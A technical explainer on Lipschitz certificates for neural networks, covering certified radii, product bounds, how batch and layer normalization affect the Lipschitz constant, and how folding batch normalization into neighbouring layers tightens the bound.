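# Batch normalization and layer normalization in the Lipschitz certification of neural networks

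## Lipschitz certificates and what normalization layers compute

A Lipschitz certificate guarantees that no change to a given input smaller than a computed size can alter the class a neural network predicts for it. Computing that size requires an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a change to its input. Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which directly affect this bound because they rescale the values passed between layers. Batch normalization and layer normalization, two widely used kinds, affect it in different ways.

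Researchers want such guarantees because of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's output. Stronger attacks have broken many of the proposed defences. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, recall that many of the defences accepted at one 2018 conference were found inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. A certificate covers every perturbation up to a given size, so it does not depend on which attacks have been tried. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, it will do so throughout the certified neighbourhood. Certified accuracy, the usual measure of success, therefore counts only test inputs that the network classifies correctly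 and whose certificate reaches a stated size.

### From the Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Let $F$ be the function that turns an input $x$ into a vector of scores, one for each class. The predicted class $c$ is the one with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant of $F$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where the bars denote the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. For a linear map $x \mapsto Wx$ this constant is the spectral norm of $W$, its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. Adding a bias makes no difference, since the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The definition applies to the scores and not to the class label, because the label jumps at a decision boundary and no function with jumps is Lipschitz. If the network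 ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, it is enough to work with the scores before it.

The margin is the lead of the predicted class over its closest rival:

$$m(x) = F_c(x) - \max_{j \ne c} F_j(x).$$

A certified radius follows in a few lines. Take any rival class $j$ and any perturbation $\delta$. The lead of $c$ over $j$ is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has $+1$ in place $c$, $-1$ in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the perturbation changes the lead by at most

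$$\sqrt{2}\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\| \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

At $x$ the lead over every rival is at least $m(x)$, so it stays positive as long as $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\| < m(x)$. The certified radius is therefore

$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the worst case, in which the winning score falls by $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt{2}$ while a rival's score rises by the same amount. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, use the same argument to prove the result for other norms, with a different exponent of 2.

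A margin of 2 gives a certified radius of 0.141 when $L$ is 10, but only 0.00047 when $L$ is 3,000. If an image file stores each colour value in 256 steps between 0 and 1, changing one value in one pixel by one step is a perturbation of 0.0039, about eight times the second radius. The second certificate is therefore valid but covers no other image in that format. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that certificates in the early literature were smaller than the usual discretization of images, even for small networks.

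The margin alone does not measure robustness, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both $m(x)$ and $L$ by ten and leaves the certified radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues give an example using an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, had a margin of 10.2 on this image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

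In practice nobody knows $L$ exactly, but the formula remains valid with any upper bound in its place, though an overestimate gives a smaller radius. An underestimate makes the radius too large and the certificate false. This is a practical danger because power iteration, the usual algorithm for spectral norms, converges from below, so stopping it early gives a value that is too low.

Treating the last layer separately tightens the certificate slightly. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of the network before the final linear layer by $L_{\text{sub}}$, then compare classes using that layer's weight rows $w_c$ and $w_j$. For each rival class $j$, $L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_c-w_j\|$ replaces $\sqrt{2}\,L$. If two classes have similar weight rows, a perturbation changes their scores by nearly the same amount, so the condition for that pair is easier to meet.

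### The product bound

The standard way to bound $L$ is to treat the network as a chain of layers. If $f$ has constant $L_1$ and $g$ has constant $L_2$, then

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))\| \le L_2\,\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L_2 L_1\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Repeating the step along a chain of $K$ layers gives the product bound

$$L \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Lip}(f_k),$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(f_k)$ is the Lipschitz constant of layer $k$. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero, has constant 1, so a network of affine layers and ReLUs has a product bound equal to the product of its spectral norms. A residual block, which adds its input $x$ to the output of an inner branch $\phi(x)$, contributes at most $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(\phi)$. The product grows quickly with depth: ten layers with a constant of 2.23 each are enough to reach about 3,000.

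The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the true constant can be far lower. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer, after a ReLU, multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. Together, the layers leave positive coordinates unchanged and set negative ones to zero, so the true constant is 1. The bound is exact only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and the ReLU between them removes nothing in that direction. In this example, the two directions are perpendicular.

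Luo and colleagues report Virmaux and Scaman's calculation of how much such misalignment might matter. Under idealized assumptions, including that neighbouring layers have independent random singular vectors, the product bound is too large by a factor of about $\pi$ at each junction between layers. Over the nine junctions of a ten-layer network, that comes to a factor of nearly 30,000. The singular vectors of neighbouring layers in real networks are not independent, so the figure is a poor guide to any particular network.

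Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant with the largest gradient they could find in a convolutional network trained without regularization. The bound was 39.9 times larger, though the search may have missed larger gradients, so the true overestimate may be smaller. By similar estimates, replacing the global constant with a local one, valid only around each input, would have tightened the certificates by a factor of 1.13, leaving a factor of 1.82 between the local estimate and the smallest adversarial perturbation an attack found. Most of the slack in the certificates came from multiplying the layers' bounds together.

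Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and no known algorithm does it in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, can tighten the bound by treating several layers at once, and integer programming can find exact constants for small ReLU networks in non-Euclidean norms. Both methods require far more computation than a product of spectral norms.

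Two other approaches to certification avoid the product. Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with an interval, computes layer by layer intervals that contain every possible result, and certifies the decision if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, takes the majority vote of the network's answers, and uses the vote to derive a radius that holds with a chosen level of confidence. Smoothing uses the network only as a black box, so it needs no bound on $L$.

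### Four normalization layers

Batch normalization permits higher learning rates and less careful initialization. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) used it to match the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one fourteenth of the training steps. They attributed these benefits to a steadier distribution of inputs to each layer, but the reason is still disputed. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) cites the rival view that normalization mainly makes the cost function smoother.

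Batch, layer and group normalization share one formula. Each takes a set $S$ of activations (the numbers inside the network), computes their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and transforms every activation $x_i$ in the set:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_i.$$

The network learns the gain $\gamma_i$ and the shift $\beta_i$ along with its weights. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The layers differ in the choice of $S$. In an image network, the activations form a block with four axes: the inputs in the batch, the channels (each the output of one filter), and the height and width of the image.

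| Layer | Statistics run over | Separate statistics for | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | inputs in the batch, height, width | each channel $k$ | $\gamma_k (x-\mu_k)/\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}+\beta_k$ |
| Layer normalization | channels, height, width | each input | $\gamma_i (x_i-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}+\beta_i$ |
| Group normalization | the channels of one group, height, width | each input and group $g$ | $\gamma_i (x_i-\mu_g)/\sqrt{\sigma_g^2+\varepsilon}+\beta_i$ |
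| RMS normalization | the $d$ features of one vector | each vector | $\gamma_i x_i/\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2+\varepsilon}$ |

A fully connected layer has no height or width dimensions, so batch normalization normalizes each unit's values across the batch, while layer normalization normalizes all the units' values for one input. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, represents its input as a sequence of tokens with one vector each and applies layer normalization to each vector separately.

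*Group Normalization* (2018) divides the channels into $G$ groups of equal size and normalizes each group with its own mean and variance, so the groups can have different distributions. The method is the same as layer normalization when $G = 1$, and the same as instance normalization, a variant from work on image stylization, when each group has one channel.

RMS normalization, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that it usually omits the shift too. For a vector with zero mean, it matches layer normalization except for that shift.

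*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes adding epsilon to the standard deviation, while the formulas here add it to the variance under the square root. The two versions give almost the same output on ordinary inputs but differ when the variance is close to zero.

### Stored statistics and recomputed statistics

During training, batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. For example, with gain 1, shift 0 and negligible epsilon, an activation of 3 becomes 1 in a batch with mean 2 and variance 1, but 0 in a batch with mean 3. Because the network in this mode is not a function of a single input, a certificate for a single input is undefined.

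Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output of the finished network to depend only on its input, so at inference they replaced the batch statistics by fixed ones. Their procedure averages the means and variances of many training batches, with a small correction for batch size. Common implementations keep a moving average during training instead. Writing $\hat\mu_k$ and $\hat\sigma_k^2$ for these running statistics, batch normalization at inference computes

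$$y = s_k x + (\beta_k - s_k\hat\mu_k), \qquad s_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

Every symbol on the right except $x$ is now a stored number, so the map is affine. It multiplies each channel by a fixed scale factor $s_k$ and adds a fixed offset. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore treat it as multiplication by a diagonal matrix. The map's Lipschitz constant is the largest $|s_k|$, which can be large when a channel's running variance is small. The resulting certificate applies to the network only in inference mode, because batch normalization computes a different function in training mode.

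Layer normalization performs the same computation in training and at inference, as *Batch Layer Normalization, A new normalization layer for CNNs and RNN* (2022) points out. It stores no running averages and calculates the mean and variance afresh for each input. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation with Lipschitz constant 1, but dividing by the standard deviation is not linear, because the standard deviation depends on the input.

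A vector of four features shows the difference, again with every gain 1, every shift 0 and epsilon negligible. The vector (1, 1, 3, 3) has mean 2 and variance 1, and layer normalization turns it into (−1, −1, 1, 1). Doubling the vector to (2, 2, 6, 6) doubles both its mean and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Batch normalization with a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 1 in every channel gives the same result for the first vector but (0, 0, 4, 4) for the second. With these stored statistics, batch normalization has the same slope everywhere, whereas the slope of layer normalization depends on the input and grows as the variance of the features shrinks, limited only by epsilon.

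Group normalization and RMS normalization also recompute their statistics from each input, so both are nonlinear at inference. A Lipschitz bound for layer, group or RMS normalization has to hold for every variance or root mean square that an input could produce, whereas batch normalization's constant depends only on values stored in the trained network.

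## How large the Lipschitz constant of batch normalization is at inference

If two inputs to batch normalization differ by a vector $v$, their outputs at inference differ by the vector with entries $s_k v_k$, where $s_k$ is the scale factor of channel $k$. It follows that

$$\sum_k s_k^2 v_k^2 \;\le\; \Big(\max_k s_k^2\Big)\sum_k v_k^2 .$$

The two sides are equal when $v$ is non-zero only in the channel with the largest $|s_k|$. The Lipschitz constant of the layer is therefore exactly

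$$\mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{BN}) = \max_k |s_k| = \max_k \frac{|\gamma_k|}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

In a convolutional network, each scale factor applies at every position of its channel, which leaves the maximum unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues give the formula for the Euclidean norm. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) show in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that it also holds for the 1-norm and the infinity-norm. The Lipschitz constant of a linear map is the largest absolute column sum of its matrix for the 1-norm and the largest absolute row sum for the infinity-norm. For a diagonal matrix, both equal the largest absolute value on the diagonal.

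A layer may have hundreds of channels, but a single one sets its constant.

### Formulas that give a different value

Lemma 1 of *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) states a different result. It leaves out the gains and gives the constant as the Euclidean norm of the vector of inverse standard deviations. The proof correctly shows that each output depends only on its own channel, so the matrix of derivatives is diagonal. It then equates the norm of this matrix with the Euclidean norm of its diagonal. That is the Frobenius norm, but the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm, which for a diagonal matrix is the largest absolute entry. For unit gains, the lemma's value is therefore a valid upper bound, but it doesn't equal the Lipschitz constant of any layer with more than one channel. If 64 channels have equal scale factors, the value is 8 times too large.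 Over 20 such layers, the product of these values is too large by a factor of about $10^{18}$.

Underestimating the constant is more serious than overestimating it, because an underestimate can make a certificate false. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) computes the constant as the reciprocal of the smallest running standard deviation, which is correct only if the gains are 1. Suppose one channel has gain 1 and standard deviation 0.25, while another has gain 4 and standard deviation 0.5. If epsilon is negligible, their scale factors are 4 and 8, so the true constant is 8. The reciprocal of the smallest standard deviation is only 4, and a certified radius based on it would be twice as large as the true constant supports.

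Gouk and colleagues include the gain but omit epsilon from their formula. This makes the denominator smaller and so overestimates the constant, which keeps the bound valid. However, the formula has no finite value for a channel with zero running variance and a non-zero gain, and trained networks contain channels with zero variance.

Power iteration is unnecessary for this layer and can give a wrong estimate during training. Tsuzuku and colleagues noticed that on a lone batch normalization layer it converges to a vector with one non-zero entry. If a different channel later becomes the largest, the vector does not change, so the estimate does not reflect the new maximum. They avoid this by adding a small perturbation to the vector at every iteration. For a trained network, it is simpler to read the maximum from the stored parameters.

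### Variance, gain and epsilon

A scale factor is large when the channel's gain is large or its running variance is small. Epsilon limits the effect of a small variance, so the scale factor can never exceed $|\gamma_k|/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Two common values of epsilon are $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which give ceilings of 316 and 31.6 for a gain of 1. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Quantization-Friendly Separable Convolution for MobileNets*, report $10^{-3}$ for the TensorFlow implementation they studied. Anyone computing the constant should read epsilon from the model, since a wrong guess can change the result tenfold.

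| Running variance (gain 1) | Scale factor, epsilon $10^{-5}$ | Scale factor, epsilon $10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 31.5 | 22.4 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 95.3 | 30.2 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 224 | 31.5 |
| 0 | 316 | 31.6 |

Epsilon has little effect on the scale factor of a channel whose variance is much larger than epsilon. When the variance is three times epsilon, the scale factor is half its maximum.

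Raising epsilon after training lowers the upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant, but it also changes the function. An increase from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ leaves a channel with variance 1 almost unchanged but shrinks the signal of a channel with variance $10^{-4}$ to about a third. *Single-bit-per-weight deep convolutional neural networks without batch-normalization layers for embedded systems* (2019) warns that performance at inference is sensitive to using a different epsilon than in training. A certificate computed with the new epsilon is valid only for the altered network, whose accuracy must be measured again.

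The upper bound on the scale factor is proportional to the gain, which the formula does not limit. A small gain can offset a small variance. For example, with a gain of 0.01, a running variance of zero and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, the scale factor is only 3.2.

A running variance is small when the channel hardly changed over the training data. The filter's weights may be close to zero, or its inputs may always be zero because the preceding ReLUs never activate. Training can leave a channel in this state. *Revisiting Pre-training in Audio-Visual Learning* (2023) writes out the gradient through batch normalization during training, and every term contains the derivative of the loss with respect to the normalized activation. That derivative is proportional to the gain, so a filter whose gain is close to zero receives almost no gradient from the loss. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during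 training, can then shrink the filter's weights further, which also reduces the channel's variance.

In other channels, the weights and inputs are of ordinary size, but the filter computes a combination of features that barely varies across the data.

### An example of real amplification

Consider a filter with two inputs, $a$ and $a + 0.01b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each has variance 1. The two inputs are nearly equal on all data. The filter has the weight row $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, which has length 1, and so computes their difference:

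$$\frac{a-(a+0.01\,b)}{\sqrt 2} = -0.00707\,b .$$

The variance of this output is $5\times10^{-5}$. With gain 1 and epsilon $10^{-5}$, the scale factor is $1/\sqrt{6\times10^{-5}}$, or about 129.

Moving the input by 0.01 in the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ changes the filter's output by 0.01 and the normalized output by 1.29. The step is less than 1% of the typical input length of about 1.4, yet it shifts the channel by 1.4 standard deviations. A step of the same length in the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, along which the data vary most, does not change the channel.

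The amplification is real and may be necessary, because this channel isolates $b$. If the correct class is the sign of $b$, then the boundary between the classes is the line on which the two inputs are equal, and a point with $b=1$ lies 0.007 away from it. No certification method could give that point a larger radius, since some perturbation just over that length changes the correct class. Removing the channel would discard $b$. An epsilon of $10^{-3}$ would lower the scale factor to 31 but would shrink the signal by the same proportion, and later layers would have to compensate.

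The scale factor equals the amplification from the filter's input to the normalized output only because the weight row has length 1. If the row were a tenth as long, the variance would fall to $5\times10^{-7}$ and the scale factor would rise to 309, but the amplification would drop to 31. A large scale factor may therefore only offset small weights. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), which presents a method for finding channels that react to an attacker's hidden trigger, takes the weights into account by bounding the Lipschitz constant of one channel by the length of its weight row times the spectral norms of all earlier layers. For a fully connected layer followed by batch normalization, the corresponding quantity for channel $k$ is $|s_k|\,\|w_k\|$ times those norms.

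### Scale factors in trained networks

The most direct measurement comes from research on running networks in 8-bit arithmetic, in which Sheng and colleagues examined MobileNetV1, a small image classifier for phones. Each filter in its depthwise convolutions reads a single channel, so it outputs only zeros if that channel is always zero. In the first depthwise layer, 6 of the 32 channels had outlying scale factors. The values in all six were always zero, so their variance was zero. With an epsilon of $10^{-3}$, the scale factor of such a channel is 31.6 times its gain.

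These outliers greatly reduced the accuracy of the 8-bit network. The conversion to 8 bits multiplies each filter's weights by its scale factor and rounds all the weights of a layer to one common grid of 256 values, so a few very large weights leave few of those values for the others. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 70.5% in ordinary arithmetic and 1.8% in 8-bit. Sheng and colleagues replaced the variance of each all-zero channel with the mean variance of the layer's other channels, which raised the 8-bit accuracy to 45.73% without retraining. *Fighting Quantization Bias With Bias* (2019) instead set such channels to zero, which reduced the loss of accuracy to 10%. The success of both repairs suggests that the extreme channels carried little or no useful information. Either repair would also lower the layer's Lipschitz constant.

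The problem extends beyond that one layer. *Do All MobileNets Quantize Poorly?* (2021) found that its trained MobileNets had unevenly distributed weights even before multiplication by the scale factors, which made the unevenness worse. Some layers needed greater scaling than others.

There is less evidence for residual networks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while holding its convolutions to a spectral norm of 1. In the layers they plotted, the Lipschitz constants of batch normalization reached about ten. An ordinary ResNet-18 may have quite different values, because batch normalization's scale factors tend to grow when training constrains the weights before them. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) plots a norm for every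 layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, but it treats each convolution and its batch normalization as one layer.

By contrast, Than reports that the product of the layers' inverse standard deviations was about $10^{-25}$, or roughly 0.056 per layer, in a ResNet-18 with 20 batch normalization layers trained on CIFAR-10. This calculation uses one variance for each layer and omits the gains, so it does not give the layers' Lipschitz constants. A layer's constant depends on the channel with the largest scale factor, and can be large even if the layer shrinks most of its channels. Than also puts the product of the weight norms for the same architecture at around $10^{50}$, so small scale factors did not make the product bound small.

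Inactive channels occur in residual networks too. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) found channels in the first pooling layer of a ResNet34 that output zero on the validation images. The ResNet34 had more of these channels than PlainNet34, a similar network without residual connections. A ReLU can make a channel inactive even when the channel's variance before normalization is ordinary, so the number of inactive channels does not show how many have extreme scale factors.

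If each of 20 batch normalization layers has a constant of 2, together they multiply the product bound by about one million. If each has a constant of 10, the factor is $10^{20}$. At the ceiling for unit gain, the factor is $10^{30}$ with an epsilon of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{50}$ with an epsilon of $10^{-5}$. If every other layer has a constant of 1 and the margin is 10, the certified radius is about $7\times10^{-6}$ when the batch normalization constants are 2 and $7\times10^{-20}$ when they are 10.

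One extreme channel in each layer is enough to produce these products, but the network's true Lipschitz constant comes near them only if a perturbation can pass from each extreme channel to the next. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that the true constant can grow exponentially with depth, but the proof is for normalization with batch statistics, not running statistics.

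### Auditing a trained model

An audit looks for extreme scale factors that an engineer can eliminate without harming the network.

1. Switch the model to inference mode. For every batch normalization layer, read the gains, running variances and epsilon, compute every $|s_k|$ and sort the results.
2. Compare each layer's largest value with its median, and count the channels that lie far above the rest.
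3. For each of these channels, compute $|s_k|\,\|w_k\|$ to see whether the scale factor is only making up for small weights.
4. Test whether the channel is inactive, and replace it with a constant if it is.
5. Recompute the layer's constant and measure the network's accuracy again.

The fourth step needs care, since a channel that is inactive on the data may still respond to a perturbation. The simplest safe case is a filter whose weights are all zero. Batch normalization then receives the same value $c$ for every image (the filter's bias, or zero if it has none), and the channel's output is always $\beta_k + s_k(c-\hat\mu_k)$. Setting the gain to zero and the shift to this number leaves the function unchanged and reduces the scale factor to zero. This is safer than deleting the channel and moving its contribution into the next layer's bias, because convolutions usually pad the border of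 each channel with zeros, so a constant channel contributes differently at the edge of an image than in the middle. The replacement is not safe for weights that are merely tiny, because a row of length 0.001 with a scale factor of 316 still multiplies some changes by about 0.3.

Replacement is also exact if the next layer gives the channel zero weight, or if the ReLU after batch normalization provably never switches on. Interval bound propagation can supply that proof. Suppose each input $i$ of the filter is known to lie between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The largest value the filter can output is

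$$\bar x_k = b_k + \sum_{i:\,w_{ki}>0} w_{ki}u_i + \sum_{i:\,w_{ki}<0} w_{ki}l_i ,$$

where $b_k$ is its bias. If $s_k$ is positive and $s_k(\bar x_k-\hat\mu_k)+\beta_k \le 0$, the ReLU outputs zero for every permitted input. For a negative $s_k$ the test uses the filter's smallest possible output instead. The bounds start from the permitted range of pixel values, so the resulting certificate covers only perturbed images that stay within that range. Because the intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, the test is most likely to succeed early in the network. In a residual block that adds the shortcut before the ReLU, the bound must include the shortcut's value as well.

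Research on pruning, the removal of unneeded parts of a network, offers tests that take less computation but cover only typical data. *Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks* (2020) treats the output of batch normalization as normally distributed with mean $\beta_k$ and standard deviation $|\gamma_k|$. If the shift $\beta_k$ equals $-4|\gamma_k|$, the ReLU should be active for only about 0.003% of values. *BWCP* (2021) likewise identifies unnecessary channels by a gain near zero and a negative shift. *Neural Rejuvenation* (2018) uses only the gain, counting a channel as dead if its gain is below 1% of the largest in the layer, and reports that removing such channels has little effect on the loss. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020) found that setting near-zero gains to exactly zero did not affect accuracy.

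These tests can miss the channels an audit is meant to find. An all-zero channel like those in MobileNetV1 may have an ordinary gain, so a threshold on gains would keep it. The normal distribution also fits it badly. When the running variance is zero, the output on the data is always $\beta_k$, whatever the gain, so the ReLU is active only if $\beta_k$ is positive.

A channel that passes such a test may also matter to an attacker. If the channel from the worked example had a shift of −5, its output would have a standard deviation of 0.91 around −5, so on normally distributed data the ReLU would almost never switch on. But from a point with $b=0$, a perturbation of length 0.04 would be enough to switch it on. Removing the channel would hardly affect test accuracy but would change the function within the region a certificate has to cover. Engineers can still remove it as long as they deploy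 the pruned network, because the new certificate does not apply to the original.

Each removal lowers the layer's constant only to the next largest scale factor. In a layer like the one in MobileNetV1, with 6 outliers among 32 channels, the constant would stay near its old value until all six were removed.

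## Folding batch normalization into the neighbouring affine layer

Folding combines batch normalization and the affine layer before it into one affine layer that computes the same function. The spectral norm of the combined layer never exceeds the product of the two layers' separate Lipschitz constants, and it can be far smaller, because a large scale factor in batch normalization may only offset small weights in the layer before it.

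### The algebra of folding

Suppose batch normalization follows an affine layer that computes $Wx+b$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the scale factors $s_k$. At inference the pair computes

$$D(Wx+b-\hat\mu)+\beta = (DW)\,x + D(b-\hat\mu)+\beta .$$

Folding replaces row $w_k$ of the weight matrix with $s_k w_k$ and the bias $b_k$ with $s_k(b_k-\hat\mu_k)+\beta_k$. A convolutional layer applies one filter per output channel at every position, so folding multiplies all the weights of filter $k$ by $s_k$ and adjusts its bias by the same formula. Engineers already fold these layers for reasons unrelated to certification. Ascend's *Fusion Support*, a guide to preparing networks for a line of AI processors, describes a tool that fuses the two layers before it converts a network to lower precision.

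The joint norm cannot exceed the product of the separate norms, because for every vector $v$

$$\|DWv\| \;\le\; \max_k|s_k|\,\|Wv\| \;\le\; \max_k|s_k|\,\|W\|_2\,\|v\| .$$

$\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm. The joint norm equals the product only if $W$ maps at least one of the input directions it stretches most into the channels with the largest $|s_k|$ and no others. Otherwise, the joint norm is strictly smaller.

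For a fully connected layer, the lengths of the folded rows give a quick estimate:

$$\max_k |s_k|\,\|w_k\| \;\le\; \|DW\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k s_k^2\,\|w_k\|^2} .$$

The left side is the largest per-channel quantity from the audit of a trained model. The right side is a valid upper bound that takes a single pass through the weights to compute.

### How much the joint norm can save

Take two uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 each, so that their covariance matrix is the identity, and let $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$. The two outputs have variances 1 and $10^{-4}$. With gains of 1 and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, the scale factors are 1.00 and 95.3. The separate bound is $1\times 95.3$, or about 95. The folded matrix is

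$$DW \approx \mathrm{diag}(1.00,\;0.95),$$

which has norm 1. Batch normalization has only restored the channel that $W$ shrank. If the rest of the network stays the same, certificates based on the joint norm have radii 95 times as large.

The same compensation occurs in any fully connected layer whose inputs have identity covariance. The variance of channel $k$ is then $\|w_k\|^2$, and the folded row has length

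$$|s_k|\,\|w_k\| = |\gamma_k|\,\frac{\|w_k\|}{\sqrt{\|w_k\|^2+\varepsilon}} \;<\; |\gamma_k|$$

for any non-zero gain. However small the weights are, no folded row is longer than its gain. A layer with 64 channels and gains of 1 therefore has a joint norm below 8, while one nearly inactive channel can push the separate bound to hundreds of times $\|W\|_2$.

If the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is $\lambda$, the variance of channel $k$ is at least $\lambda\|w_k\|^2$, and the folded row can be as long as $|\gamma_k|/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The joint norm can therefore remain large when the data barely vary in some directions. In the earlier example with two nearly equal inputs, the weight row already has length 1, so folding leaves the factor of 129 unchanged.

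Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found both situations in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. When training constrained only the convolutions to a norm of 1, some joint norms were still much larger than 1, so the batch normalization layers did amplify. When training also constrained the joint norms, those in the plotted layers moved towards 1. A certificate based on separate constants would still include the factor of up to ten from batch normalization alone.

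### Which neighbours allow folding

Folding works for batch normalization after any affine layer, with any padding and stride, because the scaling comes after the affine layer has finished.

Batch normalization can also come before the affine layer. If it computes $Dx+t$, with $t=\beta-D\hat\mu$, and a fully connected layer follows, the pair computes $(WD)x+(Wt+b)$. The scale factors now multiply the columns of $W$, and folding is again exact. If a zero-padded convolution follows, the linear part still folds but the shift does not, because the network adds the padding after batch normalization, so the border contains zeros where the formula assumes $t$.

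For example, let the filter be $(1,1,1)$ on a one-dimensional signal and the shift be 2. The shift adds 6 to the output away from the ends, but only 4 at each end, where one of the three positions is padding. A folded layer with a constant bias of 6 is therefore wrong by 2 at both ends. Storing a separate offset for each position corrects this. If $s_k$ is not zero, so does padding channel $k$ with $-t_k/s_k$, the value that batch normalization would turn into zero.

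This error does not affect the Lipschitz constant. The offset varies with position but not with the input, so it cancels in the difference between two outputs. An auditor can use $\|WD\|_2$ for the certificate and compute the scores with the original layers.

Many networks place a ReLU between batch normalization and the next convolution. A positive factor passes through a ReLU unchanged, but a negative one does not: $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2\cdot 1)$ is 0, while $-2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(1)$ is −2. For any non-zero scale factor,

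$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_k x+t_k)=|s_k|\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathrm{sign}(s_k)\,x+\frac{t_k}{|s_k|}\right).$$

The magnitude $|s_k|$ of each scale factor moves into the next layer, while its sign and the shift stay before the ReLU. The map left before the ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so $\|WD\|_2$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of all three layers together. Zero padding causes no error, since multiplying zero by $|s_k|$ still gives zero.

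Residual networks differ in where they put batch normalization. If it follows each convolution, every instance folds into the convolution before it. Pre-activation blocks are harder. As Gouk and colleagues describe them, the inner branch contains two convolutions, each preceded by batch normalization and a ReLU:

$$x+W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{BN}_2(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}_1(x)))\big).$$

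The second batch normalization follows $W_1$ and folds into it. The first one receives $x$, the output of the previous block, which the shortcut also carries forward without normalization. Folding it backwards would rescale the shortcut too and change the function. Its scale factors can only move forwards, through the ReLU and into $W_1$. With $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the two diagonal matrices, the Lipschitz constant of the block is at most

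$$1+\|W_2\|_2\,\|D_2W_1D_1\|_2 .$$

Moving $D_2$ forwards as well gives another valid bound, $1+\|W_2D_2\|_2\,\|W_1D_1\|_2$. Neither this bound nor the previous one exceeds the bound from separate constants. Either can be the smaller of the two, depending on the weights, so an auditor can compute both and keep the smaller.

### Power iteration on composed layers

The matrix $M$ of a convolutional layer is usually too large to store. With 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32-by-32 image, it has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. Power iteration estimates the spectral norm without building $M$. It starts from a random vector $u$ of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies $u$ by $M^\top M$ and rescales the result to length 1. As $u$ approaches the direction that $M$ stretches most, $\|Mu\|$ approaches the spectral norm.

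Tsuzuku and colleagues carry out the multiplication by automatic differentiation, the procedure that deep learning software uses to compute gradients. If $f$ is the layer without its bias, then

$$\frac12\,\frac{\partial\|f(u)\|^2}{\partial u}=M^\top M u .$$

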